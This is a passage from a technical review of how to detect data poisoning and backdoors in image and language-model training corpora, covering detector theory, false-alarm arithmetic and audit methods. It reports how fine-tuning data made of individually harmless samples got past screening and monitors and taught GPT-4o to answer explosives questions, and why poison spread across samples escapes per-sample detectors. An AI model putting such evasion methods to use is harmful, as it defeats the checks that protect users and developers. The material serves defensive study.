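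That last step is debatable, because a weaker backdoor can still do harm and a strong natural feature can be useful. One of the paper's examples of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, and a defender would want to keep those photographs because each additional one quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Simple triggers may not always stand out either. *BAN* (2024), which studies backdoors in trained networks, reports that the features of a patch trigger and a blended picture were less prominent than those of three more advanced attacks. It measured prominence by masking parts of a network, so this is only an indirect test of the assumption.

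Measuring strength directly would require knowing which samples have the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, linear formulas that predict the margin on a sample $z$ from the set $S'$ of samples used in training:

$$f(z; S') \approx \sum_{j \in S'} w_{zj}.$$

The weight $w_{zj}$ estimates how much training on sample $j$ raises the margin on $z$. For a feature with $p$ samples in its support, in a data set of $n$, the strength is approximately

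$$s_\phi \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j \in \Phi} w_{zj} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j \notin \Phi} w_{zj}\right).$$

The formula subtracts one average from another because the training subsets have a fixed size, so adding a sample with the feature means leaving out one without it. If images with a red square raise each other's margins by 0.20 on average, and images without one raise those same margins by 0.01, the strength is about 0.19.

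The detector looks for the set of samples that maximises this quantity:

1. Train 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and record their margins on every image.
2. Fit the weights. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this gives a table of 2.5 billion numbers.
3. Assume a poison count and start with a random set of that size. Swap images in and out as long as this increases the set's total strength. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten counts between 10 and 5,120.
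4. Score each image by how often it appears in the resulting sets, giving less weight to larger sets.
5. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new network.

If the datamodels have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, the strength estimate is off by at most $C\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$, where $C$ is a constant. The set with the highest estimated strength is then guaranteed to be exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same support size by more than twice this bound.

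This condition is demanding because the definition allows any set of samples to count as a feature. If the weights among poisoned images are roughly equal, replacing one of 750 poisoned images with a clean one weakens the set by only about 0.3%, and the datamodels would have to be accurate enough to detect that difference. The guarantee covers only results this exact, although a defender doesn't need that much precision.

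The guarantee also assumes that the defender knows how many examples are poisoned and can find the best set. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. A commercial solver took several days even on a simplified version, so step 3 uses a swapping procedure that approximates the best set without a guarantee. When Khaddaj and colleagues put the true poisoned set into the strength formula, the AUC was at least 97% for seven of eight attacks. The scores from the search had AUCs between 74% and 96%.

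The eighth attack had an AUC of only 61% at first, even with the true poisoned set. It used 2,500 poisoned images, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250. That was more than enough to create the backdoor, so one more poisoned image made almost no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 99%. To diagnose this problem, the researchers used the true list of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't have.

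The table shows how often each attack still succeeded after cleaning and retraining. The false-label attacks used two kinds of trigger. In two of the clean-label settings, the attack also altered the images slightly to strengthen the trigger's effect.

| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
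| False labels, first trigger | 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| False labels, first trigger | 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | not given | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| False labels, second trigger | 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| False labels, second trigger | 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | not given | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, altered images | 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
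| Clean-label, altered images | 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new method, removing the strongest feature, worked in every setting, but ISPL did slightly better in the first six. ISPL also lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the new method. The new method had a clear advantage only in the last two rows. This fits the table of assumptions, since ISPL should fail when the poison is correctly labelled, although it worked well against the clean-label attacks that used altered images.

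The feature-space detectors did much worse here than in their own papers. SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in most of its original tests, but here it left the false-label attacks about as successful as before. The network and triggers differed, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

Feature strength also discards a lot of clean data. At a poison rate of 1.5%, CIFAR-10 contains 750 poisoned images, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images were clean. The tests don't show what the method would remove from a clean data set, because all eight data sets were poisoned. It might well remove images of rare dog breeds.

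Each of the 100,000 small networks took about 40 seconds to train, or roughly a day on 16 GPUs for each attack tested. Training 100,000 of the CLIP models from the web-image experiments would take about ten million GPU-hours.

### Samples that are harmless one at a time

A separate limit applies to detectors that judge each sample by itself. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's language model on their own data. The attacker was a customer who wanted the model to answer dangerous questions it would normally refuse. In the main attacks, every training sample was the kind of harmless exchange the original model could plausibly have produced, and the harmful information was in the pattern across samples.

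After fine-tuning on about 1,000 such samples, GPT-4o correctly answered 98% of held-out multiple-choice questions about explosives. OpenAI's screening of the training data did not stop the attack. Davies and colleagues then added two monitors, one to detect policy violations in the model's exchanges and one to detect anything suspicious. With both monitors running, 97% and 82% of the answers from the two versions of the attack still got past them, compared with 16% and 34% for two earlier attacks that used ciphers or hidden codes.

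The reason can be put in terms of probability. Suppose no sample is more than $L$ times as likely to occur in poisoned data as in clean data. Whatever a detector flags,

$$\text{true-positive rate} = \sum_{x\ \text{flagged}} P_{\text{poison}}(x) \;\le\; L \sum_{x\ \text{flagged}} P_{\text{clean}}(x) = L \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Suppose two harmless properties each occur in half of all clean samples, independently of each other, while every poisoned sample has either both or neither. Half of the clean samples also have both or neither, so $L$ is 2, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can find at most 2% of the poison. If a defender examines 100 samples from one source, however, the probability that all of them would fit this pattern by chance is $2^{-100}$. To notice the pattern, the defender has to know which properties to compare and which samples belong together.

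Spectral Signatures and the clustering methods evaluate each sample partly in relation to the others, so they can detect a shared pattern if it shifts the representations enough. Davies and colleagues used monitors that read text, so their experiments don't show whether a feature-space detector would have detected this pattern.

Davies and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in pretraining, where they consider it intractable to examine large subsets of the data together. A corpus of a billion documents has about $5\times10^{17}$ pairs of documents, and far more groups of three or more. Davies and colleagues classify such attacks as diffuse threats, in which many individually harmless actions or data points add up to an unacceptable result.

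### Does a working attack have to leave a trace?

Poisoned data only works if it changes the model, which suggests that it can't be completely hidden. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove this with a statistical test that detects any effective poisoning. It reports error rates close to those of the best existing detector on CIFAR and a traffic-sign dataset.

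This result is compatible with the hat argument because it starts from a different assumption. Esfandiari and colleagues assume a data source that was clean at some earlier time, which gives the defender outside information that the hat argument leaves out. Their general result also guarantees only a test that does better than guessing, such as one that is right 51% of the time. Such a test might detect that hats had become common in cat pictures, but it couldn't show whether an attacker or a fashion was responsible.

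Rarer poison might also need a more conspicuous trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how trigger strength $\alpha$ has to grow as the poisoned fraction $\pi$ shrinks, for a single artificial neuron trained on bell-shaped data. It grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in a linear model, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ in a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be ten times stronger in the linear model but only about three times stronger in the other. Small networks trained on real images also needed weaker triggers when they learned their own features.

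The difference matters because the gap that guarantees detection by Spectral Signatures also grows as the poisoned share to the power −1/2. In the linear model, the trigger size needed for the attack to work therefore grows at the same rate as the size that guarantees detection. In a model that learns features, a trigger can work while being too small to guarantee detection as the poison becomes rarer. This comparison is loose because Seddik and Seddik measure the trigger in the input, while the condition for Spectral Signatures applies to representations, where training may have amplified the trigger. The loss of ordinary accuracy also gives little warning, since in their model it is proportional to $\pi^2$ when $\pi$ is small.

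An attacker might also try to hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, much as cryptography protects a secret key. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this is impossible when the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned samples. The model has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and learn it too. Experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

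Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, and it gives no method for finding poison in a corpus. The defender must already have inputs marked as triggers or non-triggers, which is what a detector is supposed to provide. The result also does not cover attacks that tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to the rule.

### When the defender knows the possible triggers

The hat argument rules out a detector that works against every attack, but a detector could still work against specified attacks. For example, *RPP* includes a proof that its method detects poisoned samples whose trigger size is within a certain range. The lower limit is fairly small, and the upper limit grows without bound as the model learns the backdoor. The proof requires a condition on the attack's target class, and the defender has to estimate one of its quantities from a calibration set.

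Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a more general theory for problems with two labels. They describe a trigger as a patch, a change to the input that doesn't affect its true label, such as a note stuck on a stop sign. The attacker takes samples with one label, patches them and gives them the other label. The defender knows which patches are possible but not which one the attacker chose.

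Whether an attack is possible depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity, the number of additional sets of inputs, outside the clean data, that a model can label arbitrarily while still labelling the clean data correctly. Suppose all clean samples lie on a horizontal line in a plane. A linear classifier can then give height any weight without changing how it labels the clean samples, so an attacker can use a patch that raises samples above the line to control their labels. If the clean data instead fill a suitable region of the plane and the classifier is a straight line through the origin, the capacity is zero and no backdoor of this kind can succeed.

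An attack exists whenever the capacity for the allowed patches is at least one. The number of poisoned samples that suffices depends on the desired success rate and on how flexible the class of models is, but not on the amount of clean data. This agrees with the near-constant poison counts in the language-model experiments, although the theorem covers a much simpler setting.

To detect poison, the defender trains a classifier $h$ to be correct under every possible patch. The loss is

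$$\mathcal{L}(h,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\text{patch}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[h(\text{patch}(x)) \ne y\big],$$

which counts a sample as an error if any allowed patch makes the classifier wrong. A clean stop sign should remain "stop" when a note is added. A poisoned sample demands the answer "speed limit" for what may be almost the same picture. No classifier can satisfy both, so with enough poison the loss stays high and the defender rejects the data. If the loss is low and there is enough data, the classifier resists all the allowed patches and any remaining poison does no harm. In a trial on handwritten digits, the training loss rose with the share of poison, as expected.

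Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering out poison and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems. If a defender can remove enough poison while keeping nearly all the clean samples, training on the rest with this loss gives a robust classifier. Conversely, a defender who can learn a robust classifier from poisoned data can use it to filter that data. For example, a robust classifier still labels a stop sign with a note on it "stop", and the mismatch with the sample's false label reveals the poison. The proofs assume that at most a third of the data is poisoned for the first result and at most a sixth for the second.

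These results also assume that neither class is very rare, that the model class contains a rule that labels everything correctly, that the loss comes from a class of limited complexity (finite VC dimension), and that there is enough clean data. Even then, the equivalence covers computing time only if the defender can minimise the loss efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers but may be intractable for other models. Manoj and Blum leave open how well the approach detects backdoors in deep networks.

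A list of the possible patches gives the defender the information missing from the hat argument. A defender who knows that a hat never changes what animal is in a picture can train the classifier to ignore hats, without finding out who put them there. The cat pictures have correct labels, so there may be nothing to filter out, and the theorems for mislabelled poison don't apply to them. But the defender has to think of hats in advance, and a web corpus contains many other objects that an attacker could use in the same way. Some of them, like the tennis ball, can't go on the list, because adding one to a picture may change its correct label.

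## What do rarity and corpus size do to false alarms, missed poison and cost?

A defender who knows the exact trigger still has to find it among millions or billions of clean items. When poison is that rare, even a detector with a very low false-positive rate can flag far more clean items than poisoned ones.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a corpus has $n$ items and a poison rate of $\pi$, and a detector has a true-positive rate of $r$ and a false-positive rate of $f$. The detector flags $n\pi r$ poisoned items and $n(1-\pi)f$ clean ones. Precision is the poisoned share of all the flagged items, so $n$ cancels out:

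$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

It is often easier to work with the ratio of poisoned to clean items:

$$\frac{\text{flagged poisoned}}{\text{flagged clean}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r}{f}.$$

Among flagged samples, the ratio of poisoned to clean samples is the original ratio multiplied by $r/f$. In the first section's example, the detector increased the ratio by a factor of about 25, from one poisoned sample for every 99 clean ones to one for every four. If only one sample in a million were poisoned, the same detector would produce about 40,000 false alarms for every poisoned sample it caught.

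### Two worked cases

At the lowest poison rate that Huang and colleagues tested, their copy of CC3M had about 230 poisoned pairs among 2.3 million. Removing 10% of the data discards about 230,000 pairs, so precision is at most 0.1% even if the detector catches all the poison. Removing 1% discards about 23,000 pairs and raises the limit to 1%. For half the flagged pairs to be poisoned, the detector could flag at most 230 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The best density score for the patch trigger caught 95% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 0.25%, which gives a precision of about 4%.

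The second case is a text corpus. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in their largest training set, which had 260 billion tokens. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, that set has 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision if the detector catches all 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,600,000 | 0.01% |
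| 0.1% | 260,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 26,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 2,600 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 260 | 49% |

The false-positive rate has to be about one in a million for half the flags to be correct. If documents averaged 500 tokens, there would be twice as many and the rate would have to be half as high. If the corpus grows tenfold while the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, the detector needs one-tenth the false-positive rate to keep the same precision.

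Small benchmarks can't confirm such a low rate. When a detector raises no false alarms on $m$ clean items, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about $3/m$, at 95% confidence. A perfect result on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would show only that the rate is below 0.006%, and that bound is 60 times the rate needed for the text corpus. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an auditor would need about three million items verified as clean.

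Balanced tests can be even more misleading. Beaumont (2022) reports in *LAION-5B* that a classifier for unsafe images was 96% accurate on 3,000 test images, half of them unsafe. If its errors were evenly divided between safe and unsafe images, 96% of the images it flagged were unsafe. With the same error rates but only one unsafe image in a thousand, about 2% of flagged images would be unsafe.

### Why a high AUC doesn't settle the matter

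The AUC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. False-positive rates below one in a million make up only a millionth of that range, so two detectors' AUCs might differ only in the sixth decimal place even if one catches all the poison at those rates and the other catches none.

A simple model gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned scores follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. Then

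$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad r = \Phi(d - z_f),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, and $z_f$ is the threshold that a share $f$ of clean items exceeds.

| AUC | Poison caught at a false-positive rate of 1% | At 0.01% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 83% | 33% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 74% | 35% |

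Real scores can be worse, because web data contains more extreme items than a bell curve predicts, such as the placeholders and repeated birthday cakes at the top of the CC3M ranking.

Published results with equal AUCs can also have very different numbers of false alarms. On ResNet-50, the k-distance had an AUC of 99.82% both for slight warping and for the faint blended picture. But catching 95% of the poison meant flagging 0.26% of the clean pairs for warping and only 0.03% for the blended picture. With 2,300 poisoned pairs in the data, that means about 6,000 false alarms and 27% precision for warping, compared with about 700 false alarms and 76% precision for the blended picture.

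Huang and colleagues prefer the AUC because a defender can't set a threshold to catch exactly 95% of the poison without knowing which items are poisoned. That is a fair objection to measuring detectors at a 95% catch rate. But a defender can choose how many items to remove, so the share of poison caught when the detector removes 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data would be more useful than the AUC.

### When discarding clean data is acceptable

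Low precision is tolerable if the defender removes flagged items automatically and has plenty of similar data. According to Beaumont, LAION's image–caption similarity filter removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidate pairs as part of ordinary curation. Losing another 1% to a poison detector is minor by comparison, even if hardly any of the discarded items are poisoned.

The defender also doesn't have to catch everything. If an attack uses $M$ poisoned items and fails when at most $T$ remain, the detector needs a true-positive rate of at least

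$$r \ge 1 - \frac{T}{M}.$$

The gibberish backdoor did not work with 100 documents. If we take $T$ to be 100, the detector has to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 90% of 1,000 and 99% of 10,000. A mediocre detector could therefore stop a small attack but not a large one. $T$ differs between attacks, and the defender usually doesn't know it.

The clean items that a detector removes are not a random sample, so the loss can be concentrated in particular subjects. Huang and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers on the vectors from their CLIP models, using seven standard image sets. After they removed 10% of the training pairs, average accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for seven of the eight attacks they tested this way. For the eighth, which used three triggers with one target, average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy on pictures of food fell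 from 54.4% to 47.1%. Chance differences between training runs could explain these drops, but an average can hide a large loss in one subject.

Discarding data is harder to justify when clean examples are expensive, as in medicine, or when most false alarms come from one minority language. Low precision is also a serious problem if each flag leads to a manual review or an accusation against a contributor.

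### Estimating how much poison the detector misses

Nobody can count missed poison directly, but an auditor can estimate the miss rate by seeding the corpus with test poison:

1. Prepare test samples whose planted behaviour is harmless, and record their identifiers.
2. Add them to the corpus before the first step that could affect detection.
3. Run the complete screening process and count how many it catches.
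4. Remove all the test samples, including the missed ones, before training the final model.

If the detector catches 80 of 100 seeds, the estimated true-positive rate is 80%. The auditor should also give an interval, because a different set of seeds would have produced a somewhat different result. When the detector misses none of $s$ seeds, the upper limit $u$ on the miss rate at 95% confidence comes from

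$$(1-u)^s = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/s} \approx \frac{3}{s}.$$

If the miss rate were higher than $u$, the chance of a perfect result would be less than 5%. The table also includes cases with some misses, calculated in the same way with the binomial distribution.

| Seeds | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

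A miss rate of 3% would leave seven or eight of 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, but 300 of 10,000, which could be enough for a working backdoor. A perfect result on 100 seeds is therefore reassuring about a small attack but not a large one.

These limits assume that the seeds are independent. A hundred seeds with the same trigger are close to a single test, because a detector that recognises one will probably recognise most of the others. If an auditor uses 20 different triggers with five seeds each and the detector catches everything, it is safer to count 20 successes than 100. The upper limit on the share of triggers that the detector misses is then 14%.

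Even this limit applies only to the kinds of poison that the auditor seeded. Catching every image with a coloured patch doesn't show whether a detector would catch clean-label poison, nor does catching rare trigger words show whether it would catch hidden preferences. The interval accounts for chance in the selection of seeds, and no statistical method can extend it to an attack that the auditor didn't think of.

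Seeding can also change what it measures. Density scoring works only if its CLIP model has learned the trigger, so that model's training data must include enough seeds to have an effect. This gives the model a known backdoor, so the auditor must not use it for anything else. Too many seeds would make the poison less isolated. In CC3M, 100 seeds would add only 0.09 poisoned pairs to an average batch of 2,048, which is harmless. But Huang and colleagues tested no poison count below about 230, so 100 might be too few for the model to learn the trigger.

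As a second check, the auditor trains a model on the filtered data, including any seeds the detector missed, and tests whether the seeded triggers still work. This measures the remaining harm, which the miss rate alone doesn't show. A comparison model trained without seeds shows how often the same behaviour occurs by chance, and tests on many subjects show how much discarding data reduced the model's performance.

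A failed trigger is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training runs vary. If three retrained models all lack the backdoor, the chance of a backdoor in any given run could still be as high as 63%, by the same formula as before. Auditors will often have to retrain a smaller model to save money, but some backdoors were much weaker in small models than in large ones. Retraining also can't test for an unknown trigger.

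### What it costs to score a large corpus

The first cost is computing a vector for every item. Beaumont describes how LAION did this for 5.85 billion images. Downloading them took ten machines a week. Computing the vectors with a large CLIP model took 32 Nvidia A100s another week, or about 5,400 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that is roughly $11,000. A smaller CLIP model processed 1,800 images per second on each processor, compared with 312 for the large one, so it would need about 900 processor-hours.

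By a common rule of thumb for text, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training it takes six. Embedding 260 billion tokens with a 100-million-parameter model therefore takes about $5\times10^{19}$ operations, or around 120 hours on a processor that performs 125 trillion operations per second (about 40% of an A100's peak speed). A 13-billion-parameter model would take about 15,000 hours, a third of the time needed to train it on the same text.

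Density scoring also requires a model trained on the suspect data. For CC3M, training took about 100 processor-hours and scoring took one. If both scale with the number of pairs, LAION-5B would need about 250,000 processor-hours for training and 2,500 for scoring. The training figure assumes 30 passes through the data. A developer would probably use fewer for such a large set, but training would still take most of the processor time. Retraining on the filtered data would take about as many processor-hours as the first training.

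Storing $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, at $b$ bytes per number, also takes $n \times d \times b$ bytes. LAION's embeddings took up 9 terabytes, which corresponds to 768 two-byte numbers for each image. One such vector for each of 260 million documents would take 0.4 terabytes. If the defender split the documents into 100-token pieces to keep short poisoned passages from being diluted, the total would be 4 terabytes, and a vector for every token would take 400 terabytes.

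Comparing every image in LAION-5B with every other would take more than ten times as long as embedding the images. The dataset has about $1.7\times10^{19}$ pairs, and comparing them all would take around 58,000 processor-hours at the same assumed speed.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of these comparisons. An index groups similar vectors, and a query searches only the most promising groups. To save memory, the index can also divide each vector into short sections and replace each section with a code for the closest entry in a small table. LAION's index used 128 codes per vector, which at one byte per code reduces 9 terabytes of vectors to about 750 gigabytes.

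The approximation is less suitable for density scores than for finding similar pictures. If the search misses some of an item's true neighbours, the $k$-th neighbour it finds is farther away than the true $k$-th neighbour, so a clean item looks more isolated than it is. Compressing the vectors also makes the distances less exact, which affects any score based on distance ratios.

Scoring in random batches needs no index. Comparing each image with the 4,096 image and caption vectors in a batch of 2,048 pairs takes about 700,000 times fewer comparisons than an exhaustive search of LAION-5B. The total number of comparisons grows in proportion to the size of the corpus rather than with its square.

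However, random batches may cause more false alarms in a larger and more varied corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 photographs of a rare beetle. In a corpus of 2.3 million images, a batch contains about 0.9 of these photographs on average, so a beetle photograph often has a close neighbour in its batch. In a corpus of 5.85 billion, the average is 0.0004, and nearly every beetle photograph looks isolated. A false-positive rate measured on CC3M may therefore underestimate the rate on LAION-5B.

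### A precedent: the audit of LAION-5B

In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse, a problem of scale similar to finding poison. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The suspected cases made up about one in 1.8 million entries, even rarer than the poison in the text example.

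Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined hash matching, nearest-neighbour searches and classifiers. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, he described the main steps:

1. Select the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe.
2. Submit their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse images.
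3. Send the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can legally inspect them.
4. Use the embeddings of confirmed images to find similar entries, and submit those to PhotoDNA too.
5. Run the images without a match through another classifier, designed to recognise new abuse images, and send its highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre.

PhotoDNA accepted about five queries per second by default. Submitting all 5.85 billion addresses would have taken 37 years, so the audit had to select candidates using scores that were faster to compute.

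The neighbour search did this efficiently. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the data set, 27 confirmed images led to 2,773 similar entries. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them, or 4.5%, roughly 80,000 times the rate of suspected cases in the whole data set. Even so, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes hash matching as the main method.

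The number of abuse images the audit missed is uncertain. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, and the audit could miss an image that had a low safety score and no confirmed image nearby. The report describes its count as "inherently a significant undercount", and Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times as high.

LAION (2024) withdrew the data set and later compared it with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and with hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links and rejected claims that the true number was many thousands. LAION's count and those claims partly concern different things, because the count is an upper limit only for images that LAION's partners already knew about.

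The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Thiel's hashes matched 1,714 links, the Canadian centre's matched 1,129 and those of a British organisation matched 18. Only 2,236 of these 2,861 matches were distinct, so about 625 were duplicates. If the two large lists were independent samples of the same material, the total would be about $1{,}714\times1{,}129/625 \approx 3{,}100$. They were not fully independent, because Thiel had also used the Canadian centre's data, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. An auditor with two independent poison detectors could use the same method without planting any seeds.

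LAION's new release removed far more than the known links. One version left out 65 million pairs, 1.1% of the data, that had a safety score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version used a score threshold of 0.45 and left out 176 million pairs, or 3.0%. In the less strict version, at most one removed pair in 29,000 was a known match. LAION judged that the loss had little effect on the data set's value. Removing so many pairs also protected the victims, because otherwise anyone could have listed the illegal links by comparing the old and new versions.

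The audit is good evidence that a small team can search billions of embeddings, but weaker evidence that such a search would find poison. Thiel could start from databases of confirmed images, but no comparable database exists for a new attack. He was also looking for pictures with similar subjects, which a public CLIP model places close together. Pictures that share only a small trigger may be far apart in its feature space.

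### Two-stage screening

The same division of labour can work for poison. A cheap score selects candidates from the whole corpus, and a slower, more accurate method examines only those. If the first stage has rates $r_1$ and $f_1$, and the second has rates $r_2$ and $f_2$ on the items it receives, the combined rates are

$$r = r_1 r_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2.$$

False alarms fall at each stage, but misses accumulate. Two stages that each catch 90% of the poison they receive catch 81% together.

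The number of documents the second stage can review limits the false-positive rate the first stage can have. Suppose people can review 10,000 of the 260 million documents, which takes about 330 hours at two minutes each. The first stage's false-positive rate can then be at most 10,000 in 260 million, or about 0.004%. At a rate of 1%, reviewers would have to read 2.6 million documents, which would take about 87,000 hours.

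The whole process also has to catch at least 60% of the poison to leave at most 100 of the 250 poisoned documents. If reviewers recognise 90% of the poison they see, the first stage has to catch at least 67%. In the bell-curve model, catching 67% at a false-positive rate of 0.004% requires an AUC of about 99.9%. None of the feature-space tests on language-model text came close to that AUC.

Adding a language model between the first score and human review makes the requirement on the first score more realistic. If the first score passes 1% of the corpus, a 13-billion-parameter language model would need about 150 processor-hours to read the resulting 2.6 billion tokens. If the later stages together catch 90% of the poison, the first score needs an AUC of only about 97.4%. To leave 10,000 documents for people, the language model can flag at most 0.4% of the clean documents it reads. In tests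 by Draganov and colleagues, a judge with no information about the attack flagged 6.0% of the clean examples in the trigger-word set, a rate that would leave 156,000 documents for people. A judge with knowledge of the attack flagged 0.07% in another set, which would leave about 1,800.

These rates may not apply to the documents that the first stage passes on, because those are the strangest in the corpus. Both the density score and the language model could flag a garbled product page. The auditor therefore has to measure $f_2$ on documents flagged by the first stage.

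Misses are even harder to measure. A random sample of 10,000 documents that the first stage did not flag would contain, on average, at most 0.01 poisoned documents, so finding none is almost no evidence about the miss rate. Running seeds through all the stages gives a much better estimate.

Human reviewers can also approve poison that a good first stage flagged. Professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label image poison, so a process that kept every image they approved would miss at least that much. For this kind of poison, removing the highest-scoring items without review is better, even though some clean data is lost. Review is more useful when a person can recognise the problem, such as random characters in the middle of an article. Grouping near-copies makes review faster because one decision can cover hundreds of items, as with the 798 birthday cakes in CC3M.

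## How does the mix of sources distort the scores, and what do provenance records add?

The false-positive rates in the previous section are averages over a whole corpus. A detector that flags 1% of all clean documents can flag almost no news articles and nearly every page in a language that is rare in the corpus. A web corpus combines many sources, and text that is normal in one can be very unusual in another.

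### A corpus with no single normal

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) described the sources of C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents from one Common Crawl snapshot. Google's patent archive supplied more text than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine translations. Some older patents had been digitized with scanning software, which misspells and drops words. C4 also contained news, Wikipedia articles, share tips and 34 million tokens from US military websites. Servers in the United States hosted about half of the pages, while those in India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 3.4% as many.

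These sources form clusters of different size and density in feature space. Product pages built from one template differ in little more than a name and a price, so their vectors lie close together. Forum posts cover every subject in many styles and scatter widely, and program code lies far from both. If source $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the corpus, the overall density at a point $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_g w_g\, p_g(x),$$

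where $p_g$ is the density within source $g$. A low value can mean that a page is strange for its source, or only that its source is small. Suppose a source supplies 0.01% of the corpus and no other source has similar pages. The density at its most typical page is then $0.0001 \times p_g(x)$, which can be lower than the density at a very odd page from a source that supplies half the corpus.

### One threshold for two sources

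A hypothetical corpus of a million pages contains 990,000 general English pages and 10,000 Welsh pages. The detector scores each page by its distance from the corpus average. Clean general pages average 20. The Welsh pages are harmless but average 45 because they lie far from the rest. An attacker has poisoned 100 of the general pages, and these average 35. Scores in each of the three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The defender is willing to discard 1% of the corpus, or 10,000 pages.

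With a single threshold, the defender removes every page that scores above 36.6. That includes 95% of the Welsh pages but only 37 of the 100 poisoned ones. The Welsh pages use up nearly the whole allowance, which pushes the threshold above the scores of most poisoned pages.

Scoring within each source replaces the raw score $s$ with

$$z = \frac{s-\mu_g}{\sigma_g},$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the average and standard deviation for the page's own source. The defender then removes the top 1% of each source.

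| | One threshold | Top 1% of each source |
|---|---|---|
| Clean general pages removed | about 430 (0.04%) | about 9,800 (1%) |
| Welsh pages removed | about 9,500 (95%) | 100 (1%) |
| Poisoned pages removed | 37 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Precision stays below 1% in both cases. The better method also misses a quarter of the poison, because the general pages vary so much that scores in the low thirties are not rare among them.

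Dividing the general pages into smaller groups could help. Suppose one group consists of template pages with an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A poisoned page in this group with a score of 15 is five standard deviations above the group's average. But 15 is below the average for all general pages, so no sensible global threshold would catch it.

Removing the same share of every source isn't always the best policy, because some sources are riskier than others. If $\pi_g$ is the poison rate in source $g$, the odds that a page with score $s$ is poisoned are

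$$\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}\times\frac{p_{\text{poison}}(s)}{p_{\text{clean},g}(s)}.$$

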